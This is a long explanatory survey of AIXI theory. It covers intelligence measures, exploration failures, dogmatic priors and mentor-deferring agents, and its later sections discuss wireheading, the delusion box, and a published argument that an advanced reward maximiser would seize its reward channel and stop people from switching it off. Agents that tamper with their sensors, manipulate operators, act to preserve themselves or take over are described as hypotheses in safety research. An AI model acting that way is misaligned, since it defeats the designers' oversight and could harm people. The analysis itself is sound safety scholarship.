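Suppose there were only three environments. A specialist earns all the reward in the first and none in the others, while a learner earns 0.7 in each.

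| Environment | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward | Weight on machine U | Weight on machine V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.7 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Second | 0 | 0.7 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Third | 0 | 0.7 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

On machine U, the specialist scores 0.125 and the learner 0.153. Machine V has a one-bit program for the first environment, and on it the specialist scores 0.5 and the learner 0.416. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

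IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is a specialist of this kind. It would earn high rewards in chess, but its overall score is very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A program that only keeps a table of which action has led to the best rewards after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit some regularity in almost every environment.

A high score does not guarantee success in any particular environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins a note for each yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. An intelligent player will have learned by then that saying yes wins money, and so will say yes and be shot, while a less intelligent player may say no and survive. A high score reflects generalisations that work on average across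 environments, with simple environments given the most weight.

AIXI has the highest score by construction. Averaging an agent's rewards over all environments with the weights 2^−K(μ) gives its expected reward in the mixture environment, and AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward in that mixture. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. So AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

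The score can't be computed exactly because K can't be. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating random programs and testing the agent in the environments they produce. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Genewein and colleagues still use the measure and regard its incomputability as the main difficulty.

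Others dispute the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including one based on reward, and finds that none is widely accepted.

### How AIXI can stop exploring too early

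Hutter acknowledged in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no agent that acts can have a guarantee like the one that limits a forecaster's extra loss, so he looked for weaker standards. One of them is asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best possible from its current situation. The strong version requires the gap between the two to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time.

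Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in every computable environment. In 2010 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior does, including AIXI. Tor Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that the proof works because AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A variant of the lever problem shows how this can happen. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives nothing at first, but may start to give 1 per pull from some cycle k onwards. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B never giving a reward and 2^−(k+1) to its starting in cycle k, and its discount factor is 0.9. A failed test of B loses the agent 0.5 once, and a successful test gains it 0.5 in every cycle from then on. Testing B is therefore not worthwhile once the total probability that B has started or ever will is below 1/11.

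Suppose the agent tests B in cycle 4 and gets nothing. This rules out the first four starting times and reduces the total chance to 1/17, so the agent never pulls B again. If B starts to give rewards in cycle 100, the agent will keep getting half the reward it could, even though its predictions about lever A will be perfect throughout.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that some agents meet the weak standard in all deterministic computable environments under the usual discounting, but that no computable agent can. Leike later constructed an agent that meets the standard and is limit computable, which AIXI is not. Hutter's survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still described AIXI as "likely also optimal in other/stronger senses".

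### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's result left open whether AIXI at least does well in simpler settings, such as predicting a sequence or choosing among levers. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that even in these settings, there is no guarantee AIXI does well unless the choice of universal machine is restricted.

Their main construction starts with any computable policy π, however foolish, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They define an environment ν that copies ξ exactly as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first action that departs from π, ν pays a reward of 0 forever. They then combine the two into a new mixture:

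ξ′ = 1/2 × ν + ε/2 × ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. Since ξ′ still gives every computable environment some weight, it is a legitimate universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call its prior dogmatic because the agent keeps to the "ideology" π to avoid punishment.

If ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 for ν and 0.05 for ξ, a ratio of ten to one, so after rescaling the agent gives ν a probability of 10/11 and ξ a probability of 1/11. As long as the agent obeys π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio.

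Now compare the agent's two options, with all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If it obeys, ν and ξ predict the same rewards, so obeying is worth whatever ξ predicts for π. Suppose that this is more than 0.1. If the agent disobeys, it expects nothing with probability 10/11 and at most 1 with probability 1/11, so disobeying is worth at most

10/11 × 0 + 1/11 × 1 ≈ 0.091

This is less than the 0.1 that obeying secures, so the agent obeys. The same calculation applies in every later cycle as long as π's expected reward stays above 0.1. The agent therefore never disobeys, which is the only way it could discover that the threat is empty.

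Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. The agent will follow π and average 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. If the agent instead chooses among several levers, a dogmatic prior can make it keep pulling any given lever that gives some reward. An agent with such a prior still satisfies all the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage.

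Bayesian agents avoid this problem in at least one important class of environments. In this class, the environment's next response depends only on its current state and the agent's action, and every state remains reachable, so no punishment can be permanent. An agent whose mixture covers only such environments is strongly asymptotically optimal if it looks further and further ahead over time.

### Indifference, Pareto optimality and the intelligence score

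A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that cares only about its first m cycles. Leike and Hutter design a machine whose programs all begin with m arbitrary bits. If the first bit is a 1, the machine flips the agent's first action, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Each later bit does the same for the corresponding action. The machine then passes the resulting actions to an ordinary program.

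With m = 1, every program in which pressing 1 gives a reward has an equally weighted counterpart in which pressing 0 does, so the agent expects the same reward from either button. With a longer lifetime, this happens in every cycle, so all policies tie and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is less of a problem than the dogmatic one, because its programs must all be longer than the agent's lifetime, and the result fails if the agent lives longer.

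Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. To beat a policy π in this sense, a rival must choose a different action from π after some history. But some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses as π does and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in that environment, so it does not beat π. The argument is similar to Shah's, which uses a utility function that gives the maximum score to whatever a policy does.

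The dogmatic prior also undermines the intelligence measure. An AIXI built on one universal machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine. To rig a test against a given AIXI, one can find its first action and put 99% of the weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. That AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

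Even on AIXI's own machine, the highest scores do not require general intelligence. With a discount factor of 0.99, a lookup table that copies AIXI's choices for the first 459 cycles and then repeats one action forever would score within 0.01 of AIXI. The table would be impossibly large because it would need an entry for every possible history.

Leike and Hutter agree that dogmatic machines should count as unnatural, which would be a reason to rule them out, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find one by letting universal machines simulate each other at random and looking for the machines that come up most often in the long run, but no stable answer exists. One could instead require that a machine have a short interpreter on some reference machine, but then the choice of reference machine raises the same problem.

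Requiring a simple machine may not exclude dogmatic machines either. Describing a dogmatic machine takes only an ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so the description can be short if the policy is simple, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its recommendations depend on the choice of machine. That seems right, but AIXI could still behave well on the machines people would actually choose.

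### Why prediction recovers and action may not

Solomonoff's predictor can also start with a bad prior, but by the invariance theorem, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. The dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 can run an ordinary machine's programs with an interpreter of about four bits. A predictor that switched to it would therefore make at most about four more mistakes on a deterministic sequence, whereas an agent that switched could lose most of the available reward for as long as it ran.

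The predictor observes the next symbol regardless of its forecast, so every confident mistake reduces the weight of the hypothesis that produced it. AIXI's predictions about the results of following its own policy also become accurate, but the false belief in a dogmatic prior is about actions the agent never takes, so its observations don't correct that belief.

A trained model can have the same fault without a strange prior. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives an example in which a safe action earns a reward of 1 half the time and a risky action earns it nine times in ten. The training data includes only the safe action. The model predicts that action's reward perfectly, so its error on the training data is zero, but it puts the risky action's chance of reward at 1/10. An agent that plans with this model chooses the safe action and earns 0.4 less on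 average than it would with the risky one.

The model can also err in the other direction, by overestimating a reward. In another of Suwandi's examples, the agent makes a series of two-way choices, say twenty. Choosing 0 every time pays 1 with probability 1/4, and every other series pays 1 with probability 1/2, but the model estimates the all-zero series' chance of paying at 3/4. Random behaviour produces that series about once in a million tries, so the error barely affects the model's average accuracy, but a planner searching for the best series will choose it every time.

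### The price of exploring more

The obvious repair is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Lattimore's agent BayesExp behaves like AIXI most of the time, but at intervals it takes the actions it expects to learn most from. It meets the weak standard for any choice of universal machine. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proposes agents that act as though the most favourable environment still consistent with the evidence were the true one. Such an agent tries an unknown lever because it might be the best, and it is asymptotically optimal if its class of hypotheses is finite or otherwise suitably limited.

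Lattimore and Hutter had ruled out the strong standard for agents that never act at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that an agent that explores at random can meet it in all computable environments if the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead. Their agent is more likely to explore when it expects exploring to reduce more of its uncertainty about which environment it is in.

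All these guarantees require dangerous exploration. To be sure of finding the best policy in a completely general environment, an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including any that destroy it. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. The standard does not penalise an agent for ending up in a trap, as with AIQI and the locked doors.

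### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied a method that explores without a separate bonus for information. The statistician William Thompson proposed the basic idea in 1933. The agent samples one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of the discounted reward, and then samples again.

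In the earlier lever problem, the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to B being the good lever, so 30% of the time it draws an environment in which B is good. When it does, it pulls B and learns whether B is the good lever. The chance that it has not tried B after ten draws is 0.7^10, or about 3%. An agent that maximises expected reward only three pulls ahead never tries B.

The method works because a hypothesis does not lose weight while the agent avoids testing it. In the example where B may not start giving rewards until late, the agent will eventually draw one of the untested starting times, even if it is improbable. Under a dogmatic prior, the agent will eventually draw an environment in which disobedience is harmless. If it disobeys and receives any reward, it can reject the threat permanently.

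Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. They don't give a rate. The agent does not meet the strong standard, because it may keep testing rare possibilities forever, at longer and longer intervals, and it loses reward with each test.

An agent's regret is the total reward it forgoes compared with the best policy for the true environment. Another theorem shows that, under some conditions on the discounting, the agent's average regret per cycle shrinks to zero if the environment allows recovery from any mistake, which the real world does not always do.

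Thompson sampling can also be wasteful when the agent already has a good option. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, and one of 100 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that always chooses the first lever earns 1 unit less than the maximum. In every environment the Thompson sampler draws, the best lever is one of the 100, so the agent tries about 50 of them on average before it finds the right one and loses about 50 units.

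### An agent that defers to a mentor

If exploration is dangerous, an agent could leave it to someone who knows what is safe. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Hutter describe a pessimistic agent that can hand control to a mentor, and is more likely to do so the more reward the mentor might gain. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design and proves stronger results.

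In effect, they make good use of the fear behind the dogmatic prior. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, for some large L. An agent that has learned to expect rewards near 1 therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. Suppose L = 99 and the agent expects 0.9 from its current behaviour. A new scheme that might raise this to 1 is not worth even a 0.2% chance of −99 forever, because its expected value would be at most 0.8.

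The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected reward, and it yields to a mentor in two cases:

- If the best value it can expect is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. With L = 99, a 2% chance of −99 forever is enough to cause this.
- At random, with probability t^(−1/3) in cycle t, a mentor takes over for a longer stretch, so that the agent can learn from it. The stretches grow with the logarithm of t.

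The mentors may be human operators or trusted AI systems. The share of time for which they are given control at random slowly shrinks towards zero. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it is still about 19% around the millionth cycle and 3% around the billionth. The expected total number of cautious handovers is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For L = 99, γ = 0.9 and an environment with a 1,000-bit description, the limit is about 686,000.

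Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor or better, except in a share of cycles that shrinks towards zero. Over T cycles, the number of exceptions grows slightly faster than T^(2/3).

The safety result concerns events that a program can recognise from the history, such as a particular kind of catastrophic action. For any such event E, the universal prior contains environments that behave normally until E first happens and pay −L from then on. No evidence can count against these environments before E happens. Their share of the agent's belief is at least about 2^−K(E), so if L is large enough, they outweigh anything the agent could hope to gain by causing E. The theorem is that if

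L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent will never cause E before a mentor does. If the mentors never cause it, neither will the agent.

This is a strong guarantee, because the designers don't have to list the dangerous events in advance. But each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L. Even ignoring C, an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of about 10^30, and a larger L makes the agent hand over control more readily. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything simple to describe that its mentors have never achieved. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop it.

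The agent is also incomputable, and replacing its mixture with a trained model introduces a new risk. Suwandi calculates that if the model's probabilities for any set of futures are off by at most b, its estimate of the agent's value can be off by (L + 1) × b. With L = 99 and b = 0.01, the estimate could be 0 when the true value is −1, and the agent would then keep control when it should hand over. Designers could raise the threshold to compensate, but the agent would then hand over more often. Even an agent that defers at exactly the right moments may choose a harmful action at other times.

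### Reasoners inside the universal prior

Leike and Hutter had to design a machine to produce a dogmatic prior. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that ordinary universal priors may already contain something similar, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the argument with examples.

The prior includes every program, and some short programs may simulate whole universes with simple laws. If life evolves in one of these universes, its inhabitants might work out that someone elsewhere is using a universal prior to make important decisions. They could then display a copy of the data that this person is receiving in a prominent part of their universe. A program that simulates their universe and reads the display would be a hypothesis in the prior. After this program had predicted correctly for a long time, the inhabitants could change the display at a critical moment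 to influence a decision in their favour.

For this to work, the rival program must have a weight comparable to that of the true explanation. Nobody can calculate the real lengths of these programs, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the laws of physics in our universe take 400 bits and specifying the camera that produced the data takes another 300, so the true explanation has 700 bits. The rival program might need 400 bits for its universe, 50 to locate the display, and the equivalent of 200 for the inhabitants' uncertainty about which data to copy. That totals 650 bits, which would give it 2^50 times the weight. The saving is supposed to arise because the inhabitants can concentrate on cameras that feed important decisions, while the direct explanation has to single out one camera from everything in the universe.

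Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the predictor's total error, so the inhabitants cannot mislead it often. But the theorem does not rule out the manipulation, because it does not determine when the errors occur, and one false prediction at the right moment could do more harm than hundreds of trivial ones. As with the dogmatic prior, no evidence can separate the rival from the truth until their predictions differ.

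The argument requires only simple laws under which minds eventually appear, which our own universe may have, rather than a short program for a mind. This answers the objection that intelligence may not be simple, since the only exact definitions of general intelligence, such as AIXI, are incomputable, and the only clear natural example, the human brain, looks very complicated.

A more serious objection is that the inhabitants live inside a program, whereas anyone who used the exact universal prior would need something more powerful than any computer. A contributor to the online discussion *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the argument therefore works only if using the prior takes more computing power than understanding it well enough to control its predictions. Another replies that such gaps are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem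 often differ enormously in efficiency. That makes a gap plausible in general but does not show that the inhabitants could predict this particular user's data bit by bit.

The objection is stronger for practical systems. A program that simulates a universe until life evolves may be short, but it would take an immense amount of computation. A predictor with limited time could never run it, and a prior that also penalised running time would give it very little weight. The argument therefore mainly gives reason to doubt that the exact universal prior is a safe ideal. It does not settle whether programs that reason strategically but need less computation could gain influence in a computable approximation.

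## What the agent maximises, reward signals and other utility functions, from 2008

AIXI maximises a reward signal that reaches it through some physical channel, and it can sometimes increase that reward without doing what its designers wanted the reward to measure. This fault is separate from those in the last section, which lay in what the agent believes or how it explores, and true beliefs would not fix it.

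In 2008 Omohundro argued that an AI would try to preserve its utility function and protect it from corruption. This is reasonable to expect if the function assigns values to states of the world. An agent that values clean rooms will expect fewer of them if someone changes its values. But an agent that values a reward signal has a reason to keep the signal high whether or not it is accurate.

### Reward signals and states of the world

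*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a compact notation for the difference. A person with utility function u judges the state of the world, s, to be worth u(s), which is the inner reward. The agent never sees this number. It receives

r = d(u(s))

where d stands for whatever happens to the reward on its way to the agent. An honest sensor leaves the number unchanged. If the agent has rigged the sensor to report 1, d turns every inner reward into 1.

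Suppose a cleaning robot's reward is the fraction of a room that looks clean to a camera. If the robot sweeps, it can keep the room 60% clean for ten cycles, and its observed and inner rewards each add up to 6. If it instead tapes a photograph of a clean room over the lens and stops sweeping, its observed rewards add up to 10, while its inner rewards may fall to 0. AIXI would choose the photograph, even if it knew exactly how dirty the room was, because its equation adds up observed rewards.

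Researchers call this wireheading. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the name to rats that went without food to keep stimulating their brains' pleasure centres through a wire. According to the online entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Partly for this reason, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* leaves reward maximisers out of its account of advanced AI and instead considers machines that value states of affairs.

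### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave four versions of AIXI a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite their observations. In each cycle the agent outputs an ordinary action and a short program. The inner environment responds to the action, and the delusion box runs the program on that response before the agent sees it. At first the box changes nothing. The four agents plan in the same way but differ in what they value and how they weight the future.

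| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal reached, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many candidate environments as possible | Not consistently |

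Take the reward-seeking agent. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The first exceeds the second when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. Experiments can bring P arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent will eventually use the box whenever r̄ is below 1.

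The goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for each cycle of delay. If three observations are enough to show success and reaching the goal without the box takes ten cycles, it uses the box once P exceeds 2^−7 (about 0.8%). The prediction-seeking agent has the box print a simple pattern, so it avoids the errors it would make while learning about a complicated world.

The knowledge-seeking agent wrote the box's program, so it learns little from the output. The output can't distinguish between environments that contain a box and differ only in the inner environment behind it. To rule any of them out, the agent has to observe the inner environment.

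Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a "simpleton" that sets the reward to 0. A reward-seeking agent with the box receives a reward of 1 as long as its own code keeps running, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It remains dangerous to interfere with, because it falsifies only the reward and can still see the rest of the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which makes it harder for them to notice threats.

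Ring and Orseau call their results statements with arguments, not theorems. Their box takes no effort to use and always works, whereas real tampering takes effort and can fail. These drawbacks raise the gain needed to make tampering worthwhile, but an agent that expects to run for long enough can still gain more than it loses.

They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable kind for general intelligence. This is doubtful, because resisting the box does not make an agent useful or safe. The agent's utility is minus the probability of its history, and each toss of a fair coin halves that probability, so it might spend its time watching coin tosses. It could also learn by destroying things to see what happens. Hibbard objects that its utility function is too specialised for most of the work people want done.

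### Why a capable agent would take over its reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument to agents whose designers have provided no such box. According to a popular article in The Decoder, they concluded that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. Cohen explains the argument step by step in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

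In the argument, the designers have a magic box that displays, as a number from 0 to 1, how good the world really is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records, and both hypotheses fit all the agent's past data equally well. Bayes' rule preserves the ratio of their probabilities until the agent does something that makes their predictions differ, such as holding a sheet of paper marked 1 in front of the lens.

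An example with invented numbers shows when the test is worthwhile. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 per cycle under either hypothesis. A cycle spent holding up the paper earns 1 if the camera determines the reward, and 0.5 if the box does, because the work has suffered. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis probability p and has n cycles left, it should run the test when

p × 0.4 × n > (1 − p) × 0.1

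With p = 0.01, 25 cycles are enough. With p at one in a billion, the agent would need about 250 million.

The reward will match the paper, which rules out the box hypothesis. The agent then knows that it can earn the maximum by controlling what the camera sees. If it merely held up the paper, people would object and switch it off, so to secure long-term reward it has to stop them from intervening. It also never reaches a point where it has reason to stop, because raising the probability of permanent maximum reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 is still an improvement. Its objective contains no term for the energy it uses, even though people need some of that energy to grow food.

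Cohen lists six assumptions, and each can fail:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. A system trained for one narrow task may never need to. Cohen replies that much valuable work requires learning the goal along the way, like playing a series of unfamiliar video games.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs tests that are worth their cost. Designers can deliberately avoid this, and Cohen has designed an agent that does.
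3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis. A chess program probably has the equivalent bias, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet, a computer and the game that the computer simulates.
4. Tests are cheap. For an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, even a short test may cost too much.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control. If the agent can affect only one sealed room, there may be none.
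6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. The interviewers point out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and that other AI systems might resist. Cohen answers that other reward maximisers would have no reason to refuse an offer of maximum reward for ever. That answer doesn't cover systems with other goals.

One of the interviewers suggests holding up papers during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that if the designers used a button to signal this, the agent could adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Each extra bit in this longer hypothesis halves its weight, but a reduction of a few bits is too small to deter an agent with a long future. Cohen would like to see research on whether designers could make the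 penalty large enough.

Alex Turner raises a broader objection in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training uses reward to select among policies, so a policy may do well without representing reward, much as evolution selected people for reproductive success but few pursue it directly. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replies that evolution is slow and learns only from actual lives, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can also penalise a policy for failing in situations that have not yet occurred. He adds that an agent that learns its task while doing it must treat some observation as evidence of its goal, and could tamper with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward.

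That reply shows that there is pressure towards reward-seeking, but not that training will produce it. Researchers now look for reward-seeking directly in trained models. The argument is much stronger for AIXI, which satisfies the first two assumptions almost by definition. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that AIXI's hypotheses include "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". If that hypothesis is true, it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If a policy for seizing the computer existed, AIXI would then find and follow it. A sufficiently dogmatic prior could still prevent this by making AIXI expect a bad outcome from trying.

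### A sealed room and a short horizon

Cohen and colleagues designed a variant called BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence, that deliberately violates the fourth and fifth assumptions. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximise only the reward of the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. By the time the agent's words can affect the outside world, it has received all the reward it is trying to maximise. It can still learn from earlier episodes, because maximising only the current episode's reward doesn't limit how much of the past it uses.

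In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and the probability of this is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability falls to zero. The agent provably comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor. Under a further assumption, which has been examined empirically, it is also proved that the agent's model of the world eventually reflects that outside events cannot affect its reward. This second proof uses a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they need.

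The agent may still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, though it gains nothing by influencing what the operator does after leaving. Cohen also warns that an agent meant to care about one hour might break the clock that marks the end of the hour. The design limits the agent to giving advice from a sealed room, so its usefulness depends on what the operator can understand.

### Learning what to value

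Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 to replace the reward with uncertainty about utility functions. He was worried that a machine rewarded for human happiness might, as LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* puts it, alter people's minds so that anything made them happy. His agent has a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each given the history h. It values a complete history at

Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

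where the sum runs over the pool, and takes the action with the highest expected value.

Suppose action a scores 1 under a utility function with probability 0.8 and −10 under another with probability 0.2. Action b scores 0.9 under both. Then

a: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2

b: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.9

The agent chooses b, although a is better under the function it thinks is four times as likely as the other. It would choose a only if it were more than 99% sure of that function. It also has a reason to ask which function is right. If it knew before acting, it would choose a under the likelier function and b under the other, for an average utility of 0.98, so an answer is worth up to 0.08.

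The result depends on how the candidate utility functions are scaled relative to each other. In ordinary expected utility, there is only one utility function, and dividing it by 100 changes no choices. But dividing only the second function in the example by 100 changes the scores to 0.78 for a and about 0.72 for b, so the agent chooses a. Someone has to decide how much a unit of one candidate's utility counts against a unit of another's, and the agent's observations do not determine this.

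The formula also leaves open how the agent should work out P(U | h). The agent judges each possible future by the values of P(U | h) that would hold in that future, and its own actions help determine which future occurs (see *value learners and wireheading*). Suppose the agent's rule is to adopt whichever task its owner names, and it would score 1 on an easy task and 0.5 on a hard one. If an open question gets each answer half the time, the agent expects to score 0.75. If a leading question always gets the answer "easy", it expects to score 1, so it asks the leading question.

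Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when some kinds of agent face this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Strict Bayesian learning about a fixed fact also prevents it, because the agent would know that a leading question brings the same answer whatever the owner wants, and so the answer would not change its probabilities. The problem arises when designers instead use a convenient rule that treats the owner's words as the values themselves.

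### Utilities computed from a model

Hibbard's proposal is to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model of its environment, the program q with the highest P(h | q) × P(q), where shorter programs have higher priors. It then works out how likely the model makes each possible history z of the environment's hidden states, and averages their utilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

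Hibbard illustrates the idea with his dogs. He cannot see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs in his mental model, not about what he currently sees.

The cleaning robot's utility could instead be the probability that the room is clean. If the robot tapes a photograph of a clean room over the lens, its model includes the photograph, because the model takes account of the robot's actions as well as its observations. The picture is then no longer evidence that the room is clean, and the utility might be 0.1. Sweeping might raise it to 0.9. The robot also has a reason to keep the lens clear, since it sweeps better when it can see the dirt.

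The designers have to define "clean room" before the robot has learned a model that could contain one. Hibbard would give the agent specifications, such as descriptions and pictures, to match against structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The agent also needs an initial training period to learn a good model. Hibbard supports the approach with two worked examples but does not prove that such agents avoid self-delusion in general.

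*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note, answers the worry about bad models by pointing out that they cause simpler failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. But a strong planner does not run into its model's errors only by chance. If the robot's model wrongly counts some strange arrangement of furniture as a clean room, a search for the highest utility will tend to find that arrangement, as in Suwandi's example of the planner that picks the one series of actions its model overrates.

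A model-based agent might also change the people whose values it serves. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) calls this corrupting the reward generator. His remedy is to judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. If the agent judges next year's world by this year's values, it gains nothing by persuading everyone to be satisfied with less, unless people already want to be persuaded.

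An agent may value some things it never observes. Suppose a donation does 1 unit of good with probability 0.7 and none otherwise, and the agent can never learn which happened. The agent can count the donation as worth 0.7, and *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that this substitution preserves expected utility. It does not preserve regret, because the best policy for the true environment would depend on whether the donation worked.

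### AIXI with any utility function

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility for each complete history, in order to model agents whose goals their designers can specify. The incentive to tamper remains, because a history contains only actions and observations. Designers can now assign a low utility to histories in which the agent covers the lens, provided that they can describe every such way of tampering.

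The utility function has to be continuous, which means that histories that agree for long enough have almost the same utility. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent gets an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in cycle t. Waiting one more cycle always increases the reward, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing.

A less familiar difficulty is that the universal prior loses probability when programs stop producing output, and an agent with a general utility function needs a value for this missing part. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the interaction ends, in effect the agent's death, with the agent keeping only what it has earned so far. Wyeth and Hutter propose another interpretation, in which the history continues but the hypothesis gives no information about how.

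Their "perilous" environment has two actions. Action 1 pays 1, and action 2 pays 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the payment arrives. Rewards count for 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. A cautious policy that always takes action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. A greedy policy that always takes action 2 receives its payment in cycle t with probability 2^−t, so on the death reading it is worth

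2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

and the agent should be cautious.

On the ignorance reading, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that works when probabilities do not add up to one. It adds up, over all levels of utility, the probability that the policy is guaranteed to reach at least that level. Missing probability counts towards a level only if every possible continuation reaches it. The result equals what the expected utility would be if the missing probability went to the worst possible continuations.

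The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst continuation pays 1 in every remaining cycle. The greedy policy is therefore certain of a total of at least 1. It has a one-half chance of reaching 1.5, a one-quarter chance of reaching 1.75, and so on. Adding up the levels gives

1 + 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.25 + … = 4/3

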